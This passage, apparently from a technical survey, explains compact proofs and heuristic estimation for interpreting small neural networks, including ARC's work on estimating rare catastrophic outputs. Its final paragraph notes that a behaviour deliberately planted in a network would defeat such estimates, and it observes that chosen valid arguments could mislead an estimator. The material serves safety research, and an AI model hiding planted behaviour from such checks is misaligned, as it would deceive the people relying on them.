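| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

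Sampling took less than half a second on average. The circuits with proofs were all input-robust, as the proofs guarantee, and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On the taxiing network, they had one more filter on average and never failed, whereas the sampled circuits nearly always did. However, this network has only eight filters, so the circuits with proofs contain most of it.

The results for patching were similar. When the researchers chose circuits by overwriting the other components with zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% of the circuits withstood every replacement from the region. Circuits with proofs were about the same size but took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

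These guarantees are narrow. Each circuit covers the neighbourhoods of only three pictures, usually of the same class, and the researchers found a new circuit for each group. They did not prove that any circuit explains how a network recognizes, say, the digit 7 in general. For the classifiers, the proof also limits only the difference between the circuit's and the network's scores for the correct class. A circuit could meet this condition and still give another class a higher score than the network does.

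A proof of faithfulness also does not explain what the circuit computes. It establishes that certain filters are enough to reproduce the network's score, but someone still has to find out what those filters respond to. Verifiers could also help test interpretations of the filters. If an interpretation predicts that an activation equals some simple function of the inputs, the verifier can treat the layer containing that activation as the output layer and search for an input where the prediction fails.

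### Activation patterns as specifications

A small box around a known picture is a convenient region for a proof, but few new pictures will fall inside it. Geng, Le and colleagues found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that the boxes verifiers could handle were too small to include the pictures in a test set. They suggested using the network's activation patterns to describe the region instead. Divya Gopinath and colleagues had already used such patterns in 2019 to infer properties of trained networks.

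In the max(a, b) network, the partial pattern "h1 is on" describes every input for which a is larger than b. On all of these inputs, the output is a. This property relates an internal activation to an output over an unbounded region, and a verifier could prove it without splitting on h1, because the pattern already fixes its sign.

For a classifier, Geng and colleagues collect statistics on which neurons tend to be on or off for each class, and turn the most consistent ones into a pattern. The verifier must then prove that every input with this pattern gets that class. A pattern with fewer neurons covers more inputs, so a proof about it is more useful. In the max(a, b) network, the pattern "h1 is off, h2 is on and h3 is off" guarantees that the network returns b, but "h1 is off" alone guarantees this too, and also covers negative values of b. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024)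 therefore looks for the smallest patterns that still guarantee the class. The paper argues that nobody could write such specifications by hand, because the sets of inputs they describe are too irregular.

Patterns taken from a trained network can also reproduce its mistakes. If a badly written 1 activates the pattern for 7 and the network calls it a 7, the network has met the specification. A proof about the pattern shows that certain neurons are enough to determine the answer, but not that the answer is right for every picture in the region, because the pattern contains no independent information about the pictures.

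## Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

If a task has a known right answer for every input, a proof can be about a network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all its possible inputs right. When the number of inputs is finite, this can always be proved by brute force, by running the network on every input and counting the right answers. They asked whether someone who understands how the network works can prove nearly as much with far less computation, using what they call a compact proof.

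### A program, a proof and a trace

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a program, C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical proof, Q, that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

for all weights θ: C(θ) ≤ accuracy(θ)

Running C on a particular trained network gives a number b, and the record of that run, called the trace, certifies that C returned b. Together, Q and the trace prove that this network's accuracy is at least b. Q is short and works for every network of the same design, so the trace makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

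The max(a, b) network gives a small example. Suppose a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 63, we round the output to the nearest whole number, and training gave h1 a weight of w instead of 1. The output then differs from max(a, b) by (w − 1) × h1, so it is right whenever this error is smaller than 0.5 in absolute value. This argument is Q, and C only has to count the pairs that meet the condition, which a simple formula can do. For w = 0.99, a pair fails the condition only if a exceeds b by 50 or more, which is true of 105 of the 4,096 pairs. C therefore returns 3,991/4,096, or 97.4%, without running the network.

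Suppose someone wrongly claims that the network always returns a. A program based on this claim would count only the pairs where a is the right answer and the output is close enough to a. It would return 1,975/4,096, or 48.2%, which is a much worse bound but still a true one.

An interpretation therefore works like the certificates used with compilers. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) make the interpretation a separate input to a program, which must return a valid bound even if the interpretation is nonsense. Without this requirement, someone could supply an interpretation that merely claims 100% accuracy, and the program could accept it. Users still have to trust Q and the program, but not the person who supplied the interpretation.

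### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on their 151 transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each network was trained on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. Its output is simple enough to write down:

scores = (weighted average of what the four numbers contribute) + (a direct contribution from the last number)

The attention layer sets the weights in the average. Each additional unit multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, but numbers close to it can also get a substantial share. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets only about 53%. The copying part of the network determines what each number contributes to the output scores. A number above about 6 contributes most to its own score. The direct contribution and the effects of a number's position are both small.

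The brute-force proof ignores all this. It takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy.

A second proof, which the researchers call cubic, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To see why this can be enough, ignore position and compare the right answer m with some wrong answer c. The network prefers m if the following sum over the four positions is negative:

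Σ e^s × (copy(c) − copy(m) + direct(c) − direct(m))

Here s is the attention score of the number at that position, and copy(c) is what that number adds to the score for c. Once the largest and last numbers are fixed, each of the other two numbers adds a separate term to the sum. The sum is highest when both of those positions hold whichever of the two numbers has the higher term. If the network is still right in that case, it is right on the original sequence. Checking 17, 40, 17, 23 and 5, 40, 5, 23 is therefore enough to cover 17, 40, 5, 23.

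Gross and colleagues call this a convexity argument because it finds the worst case by checking only the extremes. To cover the effects of position, they assume the least favorable order. This is an example of what they call pessimal ablation. They assume that the unexplained parts of a network take whatever values would do the most harm, instead of replacing those parts with zeros or averages. A bound proved under this assumption also holds for the values the network actually produces.

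The cubic proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. It is called cubic because the number of combinations of three numbers grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

### Cheaper proofs and what they lose

To take less than cubic time, a proof has to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. According to the interpretation, a number well below the maximum gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. The researchers therefore choose a gap and, for every number at least that far below the maximum, assume the worst copying behaviour of any such number. The proof counts a sequence as wrong if it contains a number closer to the maximum than this but not equal to it. With a gap of 5, the proof would count about 23% of all sequences as wrong, although the network gets nearly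 all of them right.

These proofs also bound parts of the calculation separately and add the bounds, which can give a poor result when the parts depend on the same number. Suppose a total has two parts that both depend on y. The first part is 10 if y = 0 and 0 if y = 1. The second ranges from −10 to −9 if y = 0 and from 0 to 1 if y = 1. The total is never below 0, but adding the lowest values of the two parts, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10.

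The "mean+diff" trick fixes this by moving the average of the second part, for each y, into the first. Those averages are −9.5 and 0.5, so the first part becomes 0.5 for either value of y. The rest of the second part is never below −0.5, so the new bound is exactly 0. The trick works well here because the second part varies a lot with y but only a little otherwise. Several parts of the transformers behave the same way.

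Another shortcut simplifies the table of attention scores, which has one entry for every pair of a last number and a number it attends to. If the interpretation is right, the entries depend almost entirely on the size of the attended number, so one list of 64 values can nearly replace the table, and the proof only has to bound the difference. In the trained networks, this main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

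The researchers tried 100 sub-cubic proofs that combined such techniques in different ways. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of the results:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
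| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

Some of the other combinations gave vacuous bounds. One guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

### Does more understanding give better proofs?

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values that the proof has to look up in the network because the interpretation does not predict them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of the 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 (about a billion) numbers. The cubic proof needs only about 12,800 numbers, in three 64-by-64 tables and two small tables for position.

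The proofs that left less unexplained were usually shorter, but much of this pattern comes from the huge difference between brute force and the other proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs, simplifying the attention table reduced the unexplained dimensions without reducing the number of operations.

There is better evidence that a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound. The main attention pattern was more dominant in some networks than in others, so the simplification "attention depends only on size" described some of them more accurately. Proofs that used this simplification usually gave tighter bounds for the networks it described more accurately, even though the proofs were about equally long. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the description accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

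Within one kind of proof, better understanding tightens the bound. Across the table as a whole, though, the proofs that rely most on the interpretation have the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that replaces more of the network with a summary also discards more detail, which loosens the bound.

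The advantage over brute force grows with the number of inputs. The researchers trained more networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Testing a 20-number network on every possible input would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

If the goal is only to estimate accuracy, though, random sampling is easier. The researchers used a form of it for these longer sequences and got an average of 99.5%. A proof is more useful when failures might be rare or the inputs might change. Since the proof bounds accuracy separately on many groups of inputs, anyone can reweight these bounds to cover a different distribution of the same inputs.

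### A layer that computes an integral

The transformers that find a maximum have no MLP layers, whose nonlinear functions make them harder to summarize. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied an MLP layer with 512 neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. The network uses an algorithm that Ziqian Zhong and others had named "pizza" in 2023, a relative of the "clock" algorithm:

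1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles ka and kb, for each of a few frequencies k (which here include the factor 2π/59).
2. Take the average of the two points. This gives the angle k(a + b)/2, or the opposite direction.
3. Double the angle to get k(a + b).
4. Give each possible answer c a score that is highest when kc matches this angle.

The MLP layer doubles the angle. Zhong's team had confirmed this by running the layer on every input, but that did not explain how ReLU neurons could do it.

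Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ. It responds to the input according to ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), and it adds a multiple of cos(kc + 2φ) to the score for c. The product of these two expressions is the height of a curve at φ, and the neuron's weight acts as the width of a rectangle with that height. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under the curve. That area has an exact formula:

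∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, and it contains the doubled angle k(a + b).

This interpretation gives an error bound without running the layer on any inputs. The researchers split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first half is linear, so they could handle it separately, and it contributes nothing to the integral. For the second half, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, the curve differs from the top of the neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding these differences over all the neurons limits the total error for every a, b and c at once. The researchers then add a small term because the output angles are not exactly twice the input angles. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not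 the number of inputs.

They divided the errors by the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous. The main network has four frequencies:

| Frequency (multiples of 2π/59) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors, though still not vacuous. Where rectangles overlap next to a gap, the two errors partly cancel. The proof counts both in full because Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute how much cancels.

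They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Where the integral was a good approximation in these networks, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

These bounds cover only the error in one layer's calculation, so they do not prove that the network's final answers are right, although it does answer every input correctly. The pizza account was also incomplete, which the bounds did not show. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, so the pizza algorithm barely distinguishes the right answer from the others. The network's final scores do not have this weakness and fit the clock formula better (R² = 0.98, against 0.86 for the pizza formula). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker response in most neurons, at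 twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

### Multiplying permutations

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. Each network has one hidden layer. Given two permutations of five objects, it has to predict the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. The 120 permutations of five objects form a mathematical group called S5.

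Bilal Chughtai and others had concluded in 2023 that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and others argued instead that the neurons detect cosets, which are families of related permutations, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In one typical circuit, the neurons correspond to pairs of vectors from a set of five, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Any permutation of the five objects shuffles these vectors in the same way. The circuit gives each possible answer z this score:

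score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU(v · (b − b′))

The sum covers all pairs of vectors b and b′ in the set, v is a fixed vector, and ρ turns a permutation into the matrix that shuffles the vectors in the same way. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so the first factor is b · b′. This is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the second factor is 0, so the terms that would count most heavily against the right answer disappear.

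The formula also makes an ideal version of the network very cheap to check. The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer leads the others by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The program therefore works as follows:

1. Use the interpretation, which labels each neuron, to build an ideal network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Run the ideal network once to find the right answer's lead.
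3. For each pair of permutations, bound how far the trained network's scores can be from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs for which these differences are too small to overturn the lead.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the ideal network and no score in the trained network is off by more than 4, the right answer still leads by at least 2.

On 100 trained networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The advantage should be greater for larger groups, because the time for brute force grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time for the proof grows with its square. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but for about half of them it guaranteed nothing. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain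 pairs of vectors, for instance, and others did not use the same v throughout. Among the 55% of networks without these faults, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

A similar program based on the coset explanation gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. The explanation describes real properties of the neurons, and the 0% bound doesn't refute it. But the explanation doesn't specify how the neurons' contributions combine, so the program had to assume the worst case for everything unspecified. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

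Stander's team had tested their coset explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it. They argue that an intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation but often only weak evidence for it. In a compact proof, by contrast, a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is weak evidence against it.

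### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and his collaborators see compact proofs partly as a way to grade explanations. They consider an explanation better if it gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less. *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of Topos Institute talk slides by Gross's team, argues that researchers could optimize this measure directly and use it to search for explanations automatically. Gross also discussed using proofs as a benchmark for interpretability in episode 40 of the interview podcast *AXRP* (2025).

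In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They used criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and whether an explanation is hard to adjust after the fact. They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy (a tight bound) and simplicity (a short proof). Jaburi also worked on the proofs for permutation networks, so the assessment is not independent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on a measure of simplicity, and proof length is only one candidate.

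The measure's main problem is that it also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For the networks that find a maximum, the mean+diff trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% while the unexplained dimensions stayed at about 2^13. The trick uses a fact about the networks, but someone could know that fact and still not think of the trick. We therefore can't tell from a weak bound alone whether the explanation or the proof is poor.

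Knowing exactly why a network fails on certain inputs also doesn't help raise a lower bound on its accuracy. This knowledge would help tighten an upper bound, and Gross and colleagues expect proving upper bounds to be a straightforward extension.

The existing proofs also aren't machine-checked, unlike CompCert's. Gross and colleagues wrote out Q as ordinary mathematics and ran C as an ordinary program, without putting the traces through a proof assistant such as Coq. Q is about real numbers, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic. They stated two error bounds that would connect Q to the program, but left proving them to future work. Wu and colleagues also leave out floating-point error. Anyone who relies on the accuracy bounds therefore has to trust the written proofs, the code and the floating-point arithmetic.

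All the networks are also tiny. The ones that find the largest of four numbers have 8,320 parameters and a single attention head. Even for these, the researchers found no way to bound the copying part with little computation, and had to multiply out its matrices in full. When they tried to save more computation by simplifying each matrix separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the bound was vacuous.

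Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe getting useful bounds for much larger models as an open problem. They cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Gross about fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing from renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while controlling the effect of the details they leave out. Greenspan and Berman's group hopes to guarantee, or at least diagnose, when someone interpreting a network can safely ignore its fine detail. So far this is a research agenda with no new bounds for trained networks.

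## Why small errors defeat proofs, and what estimates offer instead

Each proved pass of CompCert is exactly right, so no error carries over to the next. An explanation of one step in a trained network is usually only nearly right. A proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out, however small, and a network has a great many such omissions.

Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 terms in a sum, each of which is either +ε or −ε. If they all have the same sign, the total error is 10,000ε. If the signs are independent and equally likely, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 100ε, because the typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. With ε = 0.001, the worst-case error is 10 and the typical error is 0.1. If the network's right answer leads the others by 1, errors with random signs would change the answer less than once in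 10^21 tries. But someone who knows only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10, so they can't prove that the answer is right.

The weights and the input determine the signs of the terms in a trained network, so the signs are not really random, and on some inputs they might all agree. One could rule this out by computing every term, but the explanation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

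### Noise in the attention table

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. They call it compounding structureless error, where "structureless" means that the unexplained part shows no known pattern. The table of attention scores in these networks is the product of four matrices. In the network they studied most closely, they removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what was left of all four looked like noise. They then needed to bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product of these four remainders, since this limits how far the noise can shift attention from one number to another.

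The true difference is just under 1.85. For comparison, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by roughly 7 in the same units, so the noise hardly matters. But finding the true difference means multiplying out all four matrices, and the cheaper methods give much larger values:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainders and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then use the largest singular value of the result | 10.7 |
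| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 |
| Bound the rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four remainders | 2,732 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four remainders, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is the true maximum only if the vector that each matrix stretches most comes out pointing in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Noise rarely lines up like this, but the four values alone can't rule it out. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes very little work to compute, but the resulting bound is useless because even the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

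Gross and colleagues describe the accuracy bound they get from approximating each matrix separately as trivial. This is slightly too harsh, because the method that gives 97 still let them prove an accuracy of 29%. Multiplying some of the matrices together first let them prove 64%.

The mean+diff trick, which had helped in other proofs, barely helped here because the remainders had no simple pattern left for it to use. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise does not build up across a network's layers. If they are right, better interpretations will not solve the problem, and a proof will have to either repeat most of the network's computation or give a loose bound.

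### More features than dimensions

Superposition is one likely source of such remainders. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

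A space with 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more if small overlaps are acceptable. Two random directions in it typically overlap by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so reading off the feature stored along one also picks up about 1% of the feature stored along the other. If 100 other features are active, the interference typically adds up to 0.1, but in the worst case it reaches 1, as large as the feature itself. Even if an explanation names every feature correctly, a proof still has to bound all of this interference.

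Computing with overlapping features adds more errors. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so one neuron can compute "x and y". With 1,000 features, a separate neuron for every pair would take 499,500 neurons. A cheaper scheme uses 20,000 neurons, each connected to a random 5% of the features, and has each neuron compute ReLU(number of its features that are active − 1). About 50 neurons are connected to any given pair, and the average of their outputs shows whether both features are active:

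- If only those two features are active, all 50 neurons output 1, and so does the average.
- If only one of the two is active, and nothing else, they all output 0.
- If one of the two and an unrelated feature are active, about 5% of the 50 neurons are also connected to the unrelated one and output 1. The average is then about 0.05, when it should be 0.

The errors stay small as long as few features are active at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction for the same task in which a single layer computes many more of these pairwise "ands" than it has neurons, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves the first lower bounds on the complexity of computing this way. These results don't establish how much of a trained network works like this, but they show that a network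 can make small errors throughout while computing a function that can be described exactly.

### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its researchers now mostly aim for something weaker than a proof: a best estimate, worked out from the weights, with no guarantee attached. The idea comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If there is no known reason why two quantities X and Y should be related, their rule is to estimate the average of the product by the product of the averages:

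E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

This rule gives the typical size of the sum of the 10,000 errors. Squaring the sum produces 10,000 terms equal to ε² and almost 100 million products of two different errors. Each error is 0 on average, so the rule estimates each of these products as 0. That leaves 10,000ε², whose square root, 100ε, is the typical size of the sum.

The rule also works well for the noise in the attention table. The Frobenius norms of the four remainders multiply to 1,932, the maximum possible norm of their product. If the remainders are unrelated, each of the three multiplications typically reduces the norm by a factor of √32 relative to this maximum, because the matrices share a 32-dimensional space. The estimate is therefore 1,932/181, or about 11, while the true norm is about 12. The same four numbers that gave the worst bound thus give a good estimate, though it is slightly too low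 and so is not a valid upper bound.

Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about questions they cannot settle. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to N, and so infinitely many overall. Nobody has proved this, but most of the evidence supports it. The known corrections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise the estimate by only about 30%.

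The same argument applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with a probability of 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use this example to show that an estimate's stated probability covers bad luck, but not the chance that someone later notices a connection between the two quantities.

The proposed alternative is a heuristic estimator, a program that would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. A proof checker can't give a result until it has a complete proof, but the estimator would always have an answer and would revise it as arguments came in. The proposal lists six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change its answer. According to the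 proposal, there was no known estimator with all six.

Valid arguments could mislead even an ideal estimator, a weakness that proof checkers do not have. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them. The best estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone could therefore mislead the estimator on purpose by choosing which valid arguments to present. This makes a set of heuristic arguments less safe to accept from an untrusted source than a certificate for a compiler, which fails the check if it is false.

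Christiano and colleagues suggest logic circuits as a place to start. The simplest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In one example, the last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does, and each of those is estimated to output 1 with probability 3/8. Treating them as independent gives the last gate a 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%, chance of outputting 1. The true probability is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input and tend to give the same output. A better method must track at least some of these relationships.

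### Following averages through a network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their networks are MLPs like the max(a, b) network, but much wider, usually deeper, and with random weights. The inputs are also random, each drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over all such inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The researchers instead compute an estimate from the weights, without running the network.

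Covariance propagation, a basic version of their method, tracks the mean of every activation and the covariance of every pair of activations. A covariance is positive if two numbers tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariance of a number with itself is its variance.

1. Start with the means μ and covariances Σ of the inputs.
2. At a layer of weights W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
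3. At a ReLU, treat the incoming values as Gaussian. Calculate each neuron's new mean and variance from a formula. For two different neurons, multiply their old covariance by the probability that each one is on.
4. Repeat until the output, and return its mean.

In the max(a, b) network, a − b has mean 0 and variance 2, while b and −b each have mean 0 and variance 1. After a ReLU, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v has a mean of √(v/2π). This is 0.564 for h1 and 0.399 for both h2 and h3, so the estimated average output is 0.564 + 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.564. The estimate is exact, as it always is with one hidden layer, because the values entering the first ReLUs are exactly Gaussian.

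To estimate another layer, we would also need the variance of this output. Covariance propagation gives 0.86, but the true variance is 0.68. Ignoring the covariances between the neurons would give 1.36. The method's rule for two different neurons is approximate, and it works badly here because the three neurons depend strongly on each other. The approximation is much better in a wide random network, where different neurons are only weakly related.

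The larger of two Gaussian numbers is also not Gaussian, because its distribution is skewed towards high values. The full method, cumulant propagation, describes such departures from a bell curve by tracking further statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order are the covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. In a wide random network, each value entering a ReLU is a sum of many small contributions, which makes it nearly Gaussian, and the higher cumulants shrink as the width grows. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error is proportional to 1/n^K for large n.

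### Cheaper than sampling, under conditions

Running a network of width n once takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², or n²/ε² operations per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε², which is n times fewer. The theorem holds up to constant factors, on average over random weights, and for a fixed number of layers. It also requires high accuracy (ε² no larger than about 1/n²) and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

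Their experiments did use ReLU, in networks up to 256 neurons wide, and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. At that width, the best versions had mean squared errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same number of operations. With eight hidden layers, the estimates were worse than sampling once K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers L as (L/n)^K, so at K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the error by up to eight. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

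The method's advantage over sampling was also generally smaller when measured by GPU running time instead of operation counts, though it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to a small share of the operations, which their code carries out inefficiently.

### Rare events

Sampling is weakest when the event almost never happens. If a network causes harm only when three unrelated conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 10^−18. No feasible number of samples would turn up a single case. Estimating such probabilities, called low-probability estimation, is the main reason ARC is interested in these methods.

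The max(a, b) network shows why the higher cumulants matter. The larger of two Gaussian numbers exceeds 3 with probability 0.27%. A bell curve with the correct mean and variance gives only 0.16%, because it has no skew.

To test cumulant propagation on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs in their four-layer networks with a threshold that outputs 1 if the incoming value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. When an event is rarer than 1 in 5,695, that many samples usually contain no example of it, and sampling does worse on average than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than this, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly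 10,000 times rarer, when no method was much better than guessing zero.

One of those alternatives used samples to estimate the mean, variance and skew of the values entering the threshold, then extrapolated to the tail. It came second, so some of the benefit comes from the extrapolation and some from computing the cumulants without samples. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this line of research, also covers earlier experiments in which methods that used a network's internals beat naive sampling.

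### From random weights to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a method that reasons from a network's structure should always be able to do at least as well as random sampling with the same resources. Eric Neyman and colleagues, who proposed the principle, also conjectured that such a method can match any estimation procedure if it also has access to the record of how training selected the weights. Wu and colleagues adopt this broader conjecture, which they call bold. They give the example that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

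The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* presents the goal of estimating the probability that a model causes a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably small. If this works, developers could train a network to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that never occurs in the training data.

Wu and colleagues tried such training on a very small scale, teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by using the estimated error in place of the error on samples. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. The guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. The researchers also point out that sampling errors are independent from one training step to the next, so they partly cancel. The estimator has no random error, but it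 has a bias, which can push in the same direction at every step. Over 10,000 steps, independent errors of size ε would typically add up to about 100ε, while the estimator's errors could add up to 10,000ε.

Extending the method to trained networks is the largest open problem. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder, but they leave the details to future work. Covariance propagation has some use outside random networks, since Fischer and others used it in 2022 to train small networks to recognize handwritten digits, though without comparable guarantees. Wu and colleagues also do not know how to match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when high accuracy is required. Realistic inputs are another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or sentences.

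An estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it, whereas a loose proof visibly fails by returning a bound too weak to use. When the researchers left out two corrections, one of which concerns how a neuron's activation relates to itself, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. They could confirm this by comparing the estimates with billions of samples, but no such comparison is possible for an event too rare to sample. The danger is greatest if someone has planted a rare behaviour in the network, because the network's weights would then contain a connection that the presumption of independence misses.

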